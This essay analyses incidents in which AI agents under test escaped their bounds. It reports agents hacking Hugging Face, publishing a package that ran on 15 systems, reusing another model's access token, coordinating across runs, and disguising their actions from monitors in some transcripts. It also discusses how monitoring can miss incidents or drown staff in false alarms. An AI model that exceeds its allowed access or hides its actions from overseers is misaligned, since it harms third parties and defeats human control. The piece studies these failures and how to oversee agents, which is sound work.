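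In these cases, models did harm partly because they mistook the real world for a test. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the machines as evidence that everything was staged. This differs from the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave better because it recognises a test.

These agents also affected each other's runs, which doesn't happen in a chat test, where conversations are separate. OpenAI's agents shared methods and assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. At AISI, an agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's model had left behind.

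By AISI's counts, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are hard to use as failure rates because one agent's actions may have made the next agent's easier, in which case the runs weren't independent.

### Halts, restrictions and a lawsuit

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on outside testing companies. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

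OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. It cut network access for research work and decides case by case what may restart. Before an earlier restart on 7 July, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another within a day.

The legal consequences are still unclear. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is not a count of confirmed attacks. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face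 hack*, OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

### Who should watch, and when

Developers could not test on this scale if a person had to watch every run. If each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed took an hour to follow, one person would need about 70 working years to watch them all. With fewer tests, developers would also know less before release about what their models can do.

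Still, the benefits go to the developer and perhaps the public, while the risk falls partly on outsiders. Participants in the Therabot trial had signed up, and staff were ready to step in, but Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer had not agreed to any testing. I think this makes the usual defence of unattended testing much weaker for agents that might reach the internet than for chatbots.

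Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) suggest testing the models that are best at hacking in environments with no outside connection. This would protect third parties best, but it would make some tests less realistic, and people can still misconfigure the isolation. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

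The middle course is to have software watch every run and alert a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI now uses other models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

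The new rule about pausing may be the most useful part, because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop. On 27 June the alert worked and people investigated it, but they let the run continue.

To illustrate the workload, suppose that 5 of 100,000 runs are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Staff would get about 105 alerts, four or five of them real. Checking them at half an hour each would take about 52 hours, far less than watching every run. But the monitor would have only a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of catching all five dangerous runs, and staff who see more than 20 false alarms for each real one may stop taking alerts seriously.

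There seem to be no public figures for what live monitoring costs or how often it misses something. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack afterwards. That is roughly $300 for each of their approximately 1,300 transcripts, though the credits also paid for other analysis. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Live monitoring may be much cheaper per run, because most runs need only a quick check.

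OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, so its claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch a new kind of failure.

Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two accounts may refer to different records, but the risk of interference is a good reason to monitor network traffic separately, as the system that caught AISI's agents did.

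The Hugging Face agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator control of several groups of machines, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage. But even a reliable alert can come too late when an action works faster. Mythos 5's package was online for only about an hour and still ran on 15 systems. Software has to block actions this fast before it alerts anyone.

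In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work from within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's report would be most useful if it included the rates of missed incidents and false alarms.
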